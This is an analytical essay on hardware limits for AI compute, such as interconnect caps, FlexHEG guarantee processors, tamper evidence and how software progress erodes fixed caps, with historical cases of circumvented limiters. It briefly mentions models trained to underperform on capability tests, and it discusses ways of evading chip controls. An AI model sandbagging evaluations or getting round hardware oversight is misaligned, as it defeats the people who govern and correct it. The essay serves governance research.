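A limit on connections, called the "fixed set", leaves each chip at full speed but restricts how many chips can work together. Ansari traces one version to a request for comment from the US Commerce Department. In that version, a chip could exchange data freely within an authorised group, or pod, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside it. For comparison, the fast links between H100 chips carry 900 gigabytes a second.

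The restriction works because training normally requires constant communication between chips. At each step the chips calculate small adjustments to the model's parameters, and they must share them before starting the next step. For the imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes about a quarter of a second at 900 gigabytes a second and more than three minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. At the slower speed, the transfers in a training run of 500,000 steps would take over three years.

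Regulators could impose the cap from outside the chip, by requiring slow cables and physically separating the pods, or manufacturers could build it in. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt large training runs. They estimated that a fixed set imposed from outside could be ready in under a year. A built-in version would probably need several years of research and the manufacturers' cooperation.

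The fixed set would do little to restrain an already trained agent, because running a model takes far less traffic between chips than training it does.

### A second processor that keeps the accounts

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed sealing the AI chip and its memory inside an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which all data and instructions would pass through on their way in or out. The processor could produce signed statements about what the chip had done, or block work that broke the rules.

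The statements are receipts. Suppose three chips contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to a model. When each guarantee processor passes on its chip's results, it attaches a signed record of how much computation the chip contributed, and the records add up to a receipt for X + Y + Z FLOP. The developer can then prove to a regulator that the total is below some threshold without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

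Chips pass results back and forth, so simply adding up their totals can count the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give an example. One chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. Keeping a separate entry for every chip solves this. When data arrives with a log attached, the guarantee processor compares the log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. The first chip's log then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the other, a total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

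Data from outside the system needs separate treatment, because someone could import a partly trained model labelled as ordinary data, without the record of the computation used to train it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to vouch for large imports, or delaying them. If the devices stopped every job at 10²⁶ FLOP and delayed each import by three months, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by running ten jobs in a row.

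Most of the FlexHEG proposal is about training, but a FlexHEG could probably also serve as an adjustable speed limiter. The design calls for accurate timekeeping and access to counts of operations and memory use, which is all that a rule about FLOP/s or bytes per second would need. The rules could also change, though a new version might require signatures from a set number of governments or other parties. A chip that missed its regular update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working.

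Nobody has built the full device. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power consumption, but Ansari cites a finding that on-chip operation counting had no working prototype. One obstacle is heat, since a current chip can give off 1,200 watts and the enclosure has to release that heat while keeping tools out. Another is the overhead of encrypting the traffic between devices. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 3% of an H100's computing power for its fast links to other chips, or 11% for all traffic with its memory.

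They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own schedule makes that look optimistic for the version built into new chips. Adding the hardware to all leading designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. Ansari's survey gives a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to four years for development and four more for wide deployment.

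### Where the ratings differ

| Mechanism | What it caps | Resistance to tampering | Time to deploy | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed at manufacture | Speed, memory or precision of one chip | High if the capacity is physically absent | Years, for a new chip design | Nobody can adjust it, and owners can combine chips |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Total work or running time of one chip | Low | About a year | Full speed until the budget runs out; physical attack |
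| Fixed set | Number of chips that can train together | Medium | Under a year with cables, several years in the chip | Training methods that need little communication |
| FlexHEG | Any rule about quantities it can measure, such as the FLOP behind a model | High in design, untested in practice | About 4 to 8 years | Chips that lack the device |

The tampering ratings for licensing, the fixed set and FlexHEG come from Al Ramiah and colleagues. Ansari instead graded mechanisms by readiness: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, or speculative (nobody has a clear path to building it).

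The two papers disagree most about the fixed set. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider it easier to implement than a tamper-proof operation counter. Ansari gives networking limits built into the chip the lowest grade, "speculative", and puts operation counters one grade higher. Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish limits set by cabling from limits built into the chip, because Ansari also rates outside limits on cluster size as near-term. But the papers still differ on the built-in version, which Al Ramiah and colleagues think would take several years to develop.

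Al Ramiah and colleagues call the firmware version of licensing easy and repeat Petrie's estimate of a year. Ansari says that hardware-enforced licensing requires research and development because it would have to withstand a government with the chip in its possession, though a weaker version that used existing commercial security features could come sooner. Both can be right, because they have different opponents in mind. A regulator dealing with law-abiding companies could start with the firmware, but one worried about a hostile state would have to wait for the stronger hardware.

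They agree that FlexHEG is years away. The "high" rating for tamper resistance, however, reflects what the designers hope to achieve. Petrie and Aarne write that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The mechanisms that Ansari lists as deployable today include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls. None of them is a device that caps what a chip can do, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a limiter soon.

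### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof?

A tamper-proof device is one that nobody can alter. A tamper-evident device can be altered, but it shows signs of it afterwards, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI chips.

The argument depends on who is attacking. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid the cost of a licence, well-funded private groups, and states with their own chip laboratories. Attackers have already broken commercial secure processors, in some published cases by physical means. A state could probably defeat almost any device it held, so a promise of tamper-proofing would be false. But a state's most powerful physical methods work on one chip at a time, so using them on thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The protection therefore has to make cheating more expensive than complying for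 companies and private groups, and leave evidence when a state cheats. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material but cannot make diversion impossible.

Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states, because a single hidden flaw would affect every chip in a production run. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

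Tamper evidence is also cheaper. According to Petrie and Aarne, it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and inspectors could adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras they already use for nuclear materials.

I find this persuasive for treaties about training, but less so for a limiter.

It assumes that a cheat needs thousands of chips, which is true of training a large model but not of running one. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 3 fits in the memory of 17 H100s, and a patient attacker could tamper with 17 chips one at a time. Tamper evidence also appears only after the tampering. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between checking what a chip has done, for which tamper evidence is enough, and guaranteeing what it will do, which needs a tamper response that permanently disables the chip before the attacker can get round the rule. A capability limiter has to guarantee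 what a chip will do, so it needs a tamper response, which is harder and more expensive to provide, and a false alarm would destroy a working chip.

### Splitting the job

People may try to get around a limit on each chip or each job by dividing large jobs into small ones, just as some bank customers break up a large cash deposit to stay below the reporting threshold. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an openly available language model, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could pass on paper as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

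Slow links are a weaker barrier to such splitting than they were expected to be. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Google DeepMind, January 2025) improves on a training method called DiLoCo. DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that train separately and combine their results only occasionally, rather than after every step. The improved version also lets the groups keep training while they exchange data. In experiments on models with billions of parameters, it reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

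A follow-up, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), shows that very slow links still waste chip time. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, the chips in its tests spent only 36% of their time computing. Letting them train during exchanges didn't raise that figure, and at 200 megabits it raised the figure only from 53% to 54%. At these speeds, a developer would need roughly two to three times as much chip time as with perfect links. But the fixed-set limit of 1 gigabyte a second is 80 times as fast as the 100-megabit link, so it might waste much less chip time. Larger models have more data to exchange, and it isn't clear how well the method works at the frontier. The largest examples Ansari mentions are models of up to 10 billion parameters that start-ups trained across continents over ordinary internet connections.

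Al Ramiah and colleagues concluded that the fixed set's long-term usefulness is "increasingly questionable", and recommended it only alongside mechanisms that track total compute. FlexHEG receipts should work better, because they travel with the data however slowly it moves.

Splitting work across chips is less of a threat to a cap on one agent's speed. A language model produces each token from the ones before it, so spreading a single conversation over many distant chips doesn't speed it up much. Slow chips with slow links between them would probably keep one copy of an agent within the cap, but they wouldn't stop an operator from running a thousand copies or training a better model over a longer time.

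### The chips already sold

Receipts work only if every chip involved issues them, but millions of chips never will. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even if manufacturers put a FlexHEG in every new chip, older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these but leave about a million unaccounted for.

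These chips would be difficult to find. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre by its cooling equipment if it draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, so it is harder to distinguish. A 12-metre container can hold 100, with enough memory for five copies of Mistral Large 3. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

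Some existing chips could be retrofitted with a limiter. Petrie's licensing firmware would work on them if they have the right security features, and he suggested making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Petrie and Aarne propose replacing a server's network card with one that also serves as a guarantee processor. Both methods require the owner to cooperate, or at least require the government to be able to find the owner.

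Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registering the AI chips that lack a device and watching for stockpiles. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain, and think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. That is a reasonable compromise for controlling the largest training runs, but it would seriously weaken a human-level cap, because a gaming card that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is 250 times as fast as the speaking-pace cap allows. Old chips also stay useful for running agents long after they become too slow to train the newest models, so the three or four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for replacement would be too short.

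### Counting operations, capping ability

Even a perfect device on every chip would count clock cycles, FLOP, bytes or connections rather than measure ability. Knowing exactly what a chip computed wouldn't always help either. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security flaws, which does the same computation whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

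FlexHEG offers a partial way round this. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule under which the device would require tests of a model's abilities at intervals during training and block further training if the score passed a threshold. The device would only administer the test, so somebody would still have to write one that a developer couldn't defeat by training the model to underperform, which Petrie and colleagues call "a very difficult open problem". A chip with such a rule would in effect be one of Bostrom's tripwires. Without a reliable test, the limiter's maker has to guess how many operations correspond to human ability, even though better algorithms keep increasing what an agent can do with that number.

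## How long would a fixed cap hold?

A chip limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s stays at that speed, but agents running on it can do more every year because researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data. A cap that holds agents at human level when the chip is made will therefore be too high some years later. How many years depends mainly on how fast the software improves.

### Effective compute

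To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers use a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If software improves by the same factor g every year, then after t years

effective compute = C × g^t

where C is the physical compute. With g = 3, for example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would produce as good a model as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would today.

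Now suppose a government cuts the available compute to one k-th of what it was. Better software cancels the cut when effective compute is back where it started:

(C / k) × g^t = C

g^t = k

t = ln k / ln g

For a 100-fold cut and g = 3, that is 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years. By then, a developer who obeys the cap can build whatever developers could build before the cap existed. (Anyone without a cap will have moved on in the meantime, so the obedient developer is still behind.)

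How long a cap lasts grows with the logarithm of its strictness, so a much stricter cap lasts only a little longer. At a rate of 3 times a year, each tenfold cut adds 2.1 years, and a 10,000-fold cut lasts 8.4 years.

The alternative is to keep lowering the cap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a legal limit on training has to come down once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows. To hold ability steady, a regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year. At 3 times a year, a cap of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have to fall to about 4 × 10¹² within five years. At 60 times a year, the highest rate Barnett cites, it would have to fall to about 1.3 million FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the speed of a 1975 Cray-1. It is hard to believe that such a slow machine could support the same ability, which is a reason to doubt that this rate could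 last five years. Whatever the rate, a speed limit fixed at manufacture can't be lowered later.

### Why the published rates disagree

Estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60, largely because the researchers measured different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It is the factor by which the compute needed for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell each year. It excludes improvements to later stages of training. The transformer alone brought about a sevenfold gain, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. The rate is much quoted but uncertain. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for it, recalculated with newer data, is 1.5 to 64.

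Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of text prediction, and got 6. Any one test is useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, so they joined 38 tests into a single scale, using the scores of 179 models. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training compute and the quality of its software:

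ability = s × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here s is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating s requires models that differ in compute but not in software. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and their average s was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

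The main weakness is the estimate of s, which rests on only 12 models and differs among the three families. It is 4 for one family and 20 for another, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. If s is 1, software isn't improving and a cap lasts forever, while if s is 50, a 100-fold cut lasts 14 months.

The same study gives a more direct picture of a fixed cap. With training compute held constant, better software alone would add about 0.3 units of ability a year, over half the 0.55 units by which the best models were actually improving. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 2.65. At 0.3 a year, developers limited to GPT-4's training compute would cover that distance in three and a half years. (The study's range for the yearly gain, 0.1 to 0.5 units, turns this into anything from two years to ten.)

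The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation where Barnett also works. Its simpler method takes a score on a broad index of tests, finds the model that reached it with the least training compute, and measures how quickly later models reach it with less. Each score gives its own rate. The median was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was nearly 60-fold.

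Some individual results look absurd. One score gave a rate of about 30,000 times a year, and another gave 2. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had wasted so much compute that almost any successor would look efficient. When the author recalculated without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests. The author's overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

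Catching up can also take less training compute than leading. Once someone has trained a large model, other developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a shortcut known as distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

The rate that applies therefore depends on who the cap covers. If it covers only some countries or companies, they can learn from the models of those outside it, and the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 apply. A cap on everyone would leave no new larger models to copy, so the cut should last longer, though people could still learn from the models that existed when the cap began.

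| Yearly gain | Source | What it measures | Time to cancel a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for equally good text prediction, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6 (range 1 to 50) | Ho and colleagues | Training compute for equal ability across 38 tests | 2.6 years |
| 10 (range 2 to 50) | Epoch AI | A best guess for all stages of training | 2 years |
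| 16 | MIRI, median | Least training compute for a score that others have already reached | 1.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | The same | 1.1 years |

These rates are all for training, but a limiter restricts the machine that runs a finished agent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a study of prices that gives the nearest equivalent for running. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the study found that the algorithms for running models became about 3 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 100-fold cut in running speed would also last about four years.

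The cap could hold for less time if the limiter doesn't restrict training. Developers could then spend more and more compute on training small models that run well under the cap, so physical compute would grow as well as g.

### The ten-gigabyte limit, eight years on

One proposed cap is old enough to test. In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy called more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe for an agent.

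At 16 bits per parameter, the usual format for training, a 10-gigabyte disk holds a model of 5 billion parameters. But engineers can round each parameter to 4 bits, usually with only a modest loss of quality, and the same disk then has just enough room for a model four times as large, with 20 billion parameters.

Even without it, the limit allows surprisingly capable models. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a model from the South Korean company LG, has 1.2 billion parameters, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In MIRI's data, it had scored at least 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, by July 2025. The original GPT-4, the strongest model in the world when it came out in 2023, scores 21.5.

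A model a quarter of the permitted size may still be worse than GPT-4 at some tasks. The index favours the kinds of task that developers have recently been training for, and EXAONE's score includes the benefit of all the reasoning it writes out before answering. The critic who had questioned the method admitted that he had "no idea what's going on with that model". A small model can also store fewer facts. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-20b is only slightly over the limit, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and would need 350 gigabytes at 16 bits.

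The lag between large and small models depends on the level of ability. Llama 3.1 405B passed 25 points in July 2024, so EXAONE, at about one 340th of the size, matched it within a year. MIRI's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is a better guide for a somewhat larger machine, such as one with a gaming card that has 24 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, though it is less than half the size.

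The cap still excludes the best models. The leading open ones take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, or 100 times what Trazzi and Yampolskiy allowed. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large open model, scored 65.9 on the same index. But the models that fit under the cap now are roughly as capable as the best that any laboratory could build in 2023.

Their preferred limit of 10 megabits has lasted much better. It has room for 2.5 million parameters at 4 bits each, about a 500th as many as EXAONE has. It has probably lasted because it is too strict for any useful general agent to fit, which they had worried about.

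### More ability from the same chip

An agent can also become more capable while its parameters and its chip stay the same.

An agent under a fixed cap could become more capable by thinking for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, scored 41 points on the index without reasoning and 50 with it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning improved the first reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. At 3 times a year, a tenfold gain is about two years of progress.

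A cap on speed does little to prevent this. At five tokens a second, the speaking pace used earlier, an agent can write 144,000 tokens of reasoning in an eight-hour night and about three million in a week. Reasoning at that pace is too slow for a conversation but fast enough to plan a burglary. A budget of operations, like the prepaid licence, would restrict long reasoning better, provided the regulator sets it per task rather than per week. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of reasoning turn out to need large clusters, they may be possible only where inspectors are already watching.

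Tools also let a capped agent do more with the same number of operations. A large language model does tens of billions of operations to produce one token and may still get a long multiplication wrong, while a calculator program gets it right with a handful. A capped agent that can write and run its own programs should therefore use its operations to decide what to calculate and leave the calculating to ordinary software. If that software runs on someone else's machine, as a search engine does, its operations don't count towards the cap. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate that improvements made after the main training, a category that includes tool use, each usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have.

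Finally, an agent can save its results. Before electronic calculators, navigators and engineers used printed tables of logarithms, which let them multiply large numbers by looking up entries and adding. Somebody had done the hard arithmetic once, and everyone with the book could reuse it. Similarly, an agent that spends a week working out how to do a job can write down the method, and the next time, it or its copies can follow the notes in minutes.

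A storage limit restricts this, which is a reason to keep one even though good models fit within it. But 10 gigabytes can hold a lot of notes. EXAONE would leave 7.6 gigabytes of the disk free, enough for more than half of the compressed English Wikipedia as Trazzi and Yampolskiy measured it.

Limits on speed, memory and storage therefore need to be combined with a limit on the agent's working time and with the confinement that any limiter depends on.

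### Would a cap slow the research as well?

The cancellation formula assumes that g doesn't depend on compute, which may be wrong. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take a lot of chips, so a cap might slow the progress that would otherwise cancel it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a model. They write A for the efficiency of algorithms and E for the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and assume that

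dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. It also halves the growth of the "time horizon" being forecast, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts.

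Under the model, if compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI projects, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 rather than 2029.

A cap that stopped E from growing at all would have a larger effect. In this model, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose, for example, that β = 1 and algorithms are improving 3-fold a year when experimental compute stops growing. From then on, A gains the same amount each year rather than the same multiple, and a 100-fold improvement takes 99 / ln 3, or about 90 years, instead of 4.2. With β = 0.5 it takes about 16 years. Nobody knows the right value of β, but the example shows that how long a cap lasts could depend heavily on whether research needs growing amounts of compute.

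Whitfill and colleagues leave human researchers out of their model's main equation, an assumption they acknowledge is contestable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists both labour and experimental compute as possible bottlenecks, and says that compute is more likely to be one if clever researchers can't make up for a shortage of it.

There is some experimental evidence that progress depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested made training about 8 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. With published estimates for untested improvements added, the total gain was still under 100 times, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000 times for 2012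 to 2023.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, it was about 8-fold for models of modest quality and 29-fold for better ones. Extending this to the training runs of 2023, they estimate a total gain from all improvements of 3,360-fold, much closer to the earlier estimate. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they suggest that a decade of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain. At that rate, about 1.35-fold a year, a 100-fold cut would last 15 years.

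This suggests a cap could last, but the evidence is limited. An H100 does 10¹⁶ FLOP in ten seconds, and nobody has proposed a training limit anywhere near that low. Epoch AI also points out that the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about 10²³ FLOP are a "heroic" extrapolation. The experiments also didn't cover later stages of training or better data, which Epoch AI thinks is probably why models kept improving in a recent year when training compute hardly grew.

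Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked more directly at how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original publication gave enough detail, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

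A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, as would a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A cap on total computation and a cap on hardware would exclude different work. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total computation, but several of these needed a great deal of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, was developed on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. The transformer needed little hardware and little total computation. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design, and a single H100 at peak speed could perform the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of their published experiments in about 11 hours.

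Counting innovations gives them all equal weight, although some matter more than others. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain up to 2023 to the transformer, which either cap would have allowed. But its inventors couldn't have known from eight chips how much better it would become at a much larger scale. Finding that out took far more compute. Barnett's figures leave out most such follow-up work, along with failed experiments and anything that companies kept secret, so they understate how much compute the research used. However, researchers with few chips would also waste less compute, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early, so their discoveries might need less than the record suggests.

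Caps of this size may also constrain innovation more in future than they would have in the past. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total used rose about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware will be about 1,000 H100s.

American export controls on China are a partial test of a fixed cap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still built highly competitive models by using memory more efficiently and training on data that other models had generated. A shortage can therefore push developers towards better software, but we can't infer from this what would happen under a worldwide cap, because the controls were leaky and researchers elsewhere were still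 running large experiments and publishing some of the results.

Barnett's later paper concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some research too if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. He suggests tracking the researchers who can advance the leading models, still a fairly small group, and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be intrusive. AI systems may also come to do such research themselves, and interviews with people would then miss much of it. A human-level limiter wouldn't prevent that, because it would allow as many agents as the available chips could run, each as good at research as a person. Only a shortage of chips for experiments would hold them back.

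## What happened to earlier hardware limiters?

Manufacturers and governments have been fitting limiters to other machines for decades. Public records document four of them well enough to show what happened once operators had the machines: a limiter on graphics cards, a restriction on AI chips for export, the emission controls on diesel pickups and the locks on nuclear weapons.

### Graphics cards that mined at half speed

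In 2021, anyone with a fast graphics card could earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, by having the card repeat a certain calculation as fast as possible. People called this mining, and the number of calculations per second was the hash rate. Miners bought so many cards that gamers had trouble finding any.

Nvidia responded by putting a mining limiter on the RTX 3060, released in February 2021, and in May it announced one for newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* described the change as halving the hash rate. Nvidia labelled the new cards "Lite Hash Rate", and cards already sold kept their full mining speed.

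Gamers wanted the limit because it would leave more cards for them and had no downside for them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason for the limit. According to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021), the company had launched a separate product for miners in February and reported $150 million in mining-specific sales for the first quarter. Miners wanted the limit removed and had a lot of money at stake, since their total revenue from Ethereum reached a record that April.

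The RTX 3060's limiter failed first, because Nvidia accidentally undid it, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* recounts. Nvidia's May announcement did not mention the earlier version's weakness, according to HEXUS's *Nvidia announces GeForce RTX 30 series LHR graphics cards*. An improved version went on sale at the end of that month, and NiceHash, which makes mining software, then recovered the lost mining speed in stages.

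| Date | Cards | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2021 | Newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Limited cards then on sale | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | All limited cards except two models | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | The two remaining models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 | 90% |

The improved limiter therefore worked fully for about three months. In August, miners regained two-fifths of the speed they had lost, and within a year they had regained nearly all of it. A Polish testing team independently confirmed the full recovery. The last two models, released in 2022, had a revised limiter. It lasted less than five months, based on the failure date given in TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

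It's harder to say whether the limiter served its purpose while it worked. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, but mining had also become less profitable, which may explain the fall. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter was needed for about 16 months. It worked fully for the first three and partly for the next nine, a decent record for a temporary measure.

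### AI chips cut down for China

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow China's military use of AI. Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling chips in China by reducing either one to below its threshold.

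Nvidia's A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and the newer H100 with slower links to other chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, the rule never limited the processing performance of the chips that Chinese companies could buy. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, puts the speed of the H800's links within a server at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 for the H100. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but AI developers hardly use.

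This was a mild restriction. A transfer that takes a quarter of a second on an H100's links takes about half a second on an H800's, whereas the "fixed set" would make it take minutes.

DeepSeek worked around the slow links by organizing the training so that its chips exchanged less data and kept calculating during many of the exchanges. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time, though it was worse than both at factual questions in English. The company estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research.

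Some people doubted these figures, but they are at least arithmetically possible. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Divided by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, this is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, which is about a third of an H100's peak speed at 16 bits and an ordinary rate for a large training run.

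*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's training run with that of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on unrestricted H100s and produced a model that was no better. DeepSeek needed only an eleventh of the chip-hours. Most of this saving probably came from the model's design rather than the chips, because Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. The H800's slower links may have required some extra effort from DeepSeek, but the better design saved far more than that.

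DeepSeek's chief executive complained about American policy, saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This suggests that limiting how many advanced chips a company can get constrains it more than limiting how fast those chips exchange data.

### Why the measure changed

By October 2023, American officials had also concluded that connection speed was the wrong thing to cap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports their view that the China-specific chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule restricted chips above the existing performance threshold regardless of connection speed, and added a threshold for performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the chip.

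The density threshold is aimed at buyers who replace one large chip with several small ones. A chip half the size of a restricted one has half the performance but the same density, so the rule can still apply to it. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, says this was the threshold's purpose.

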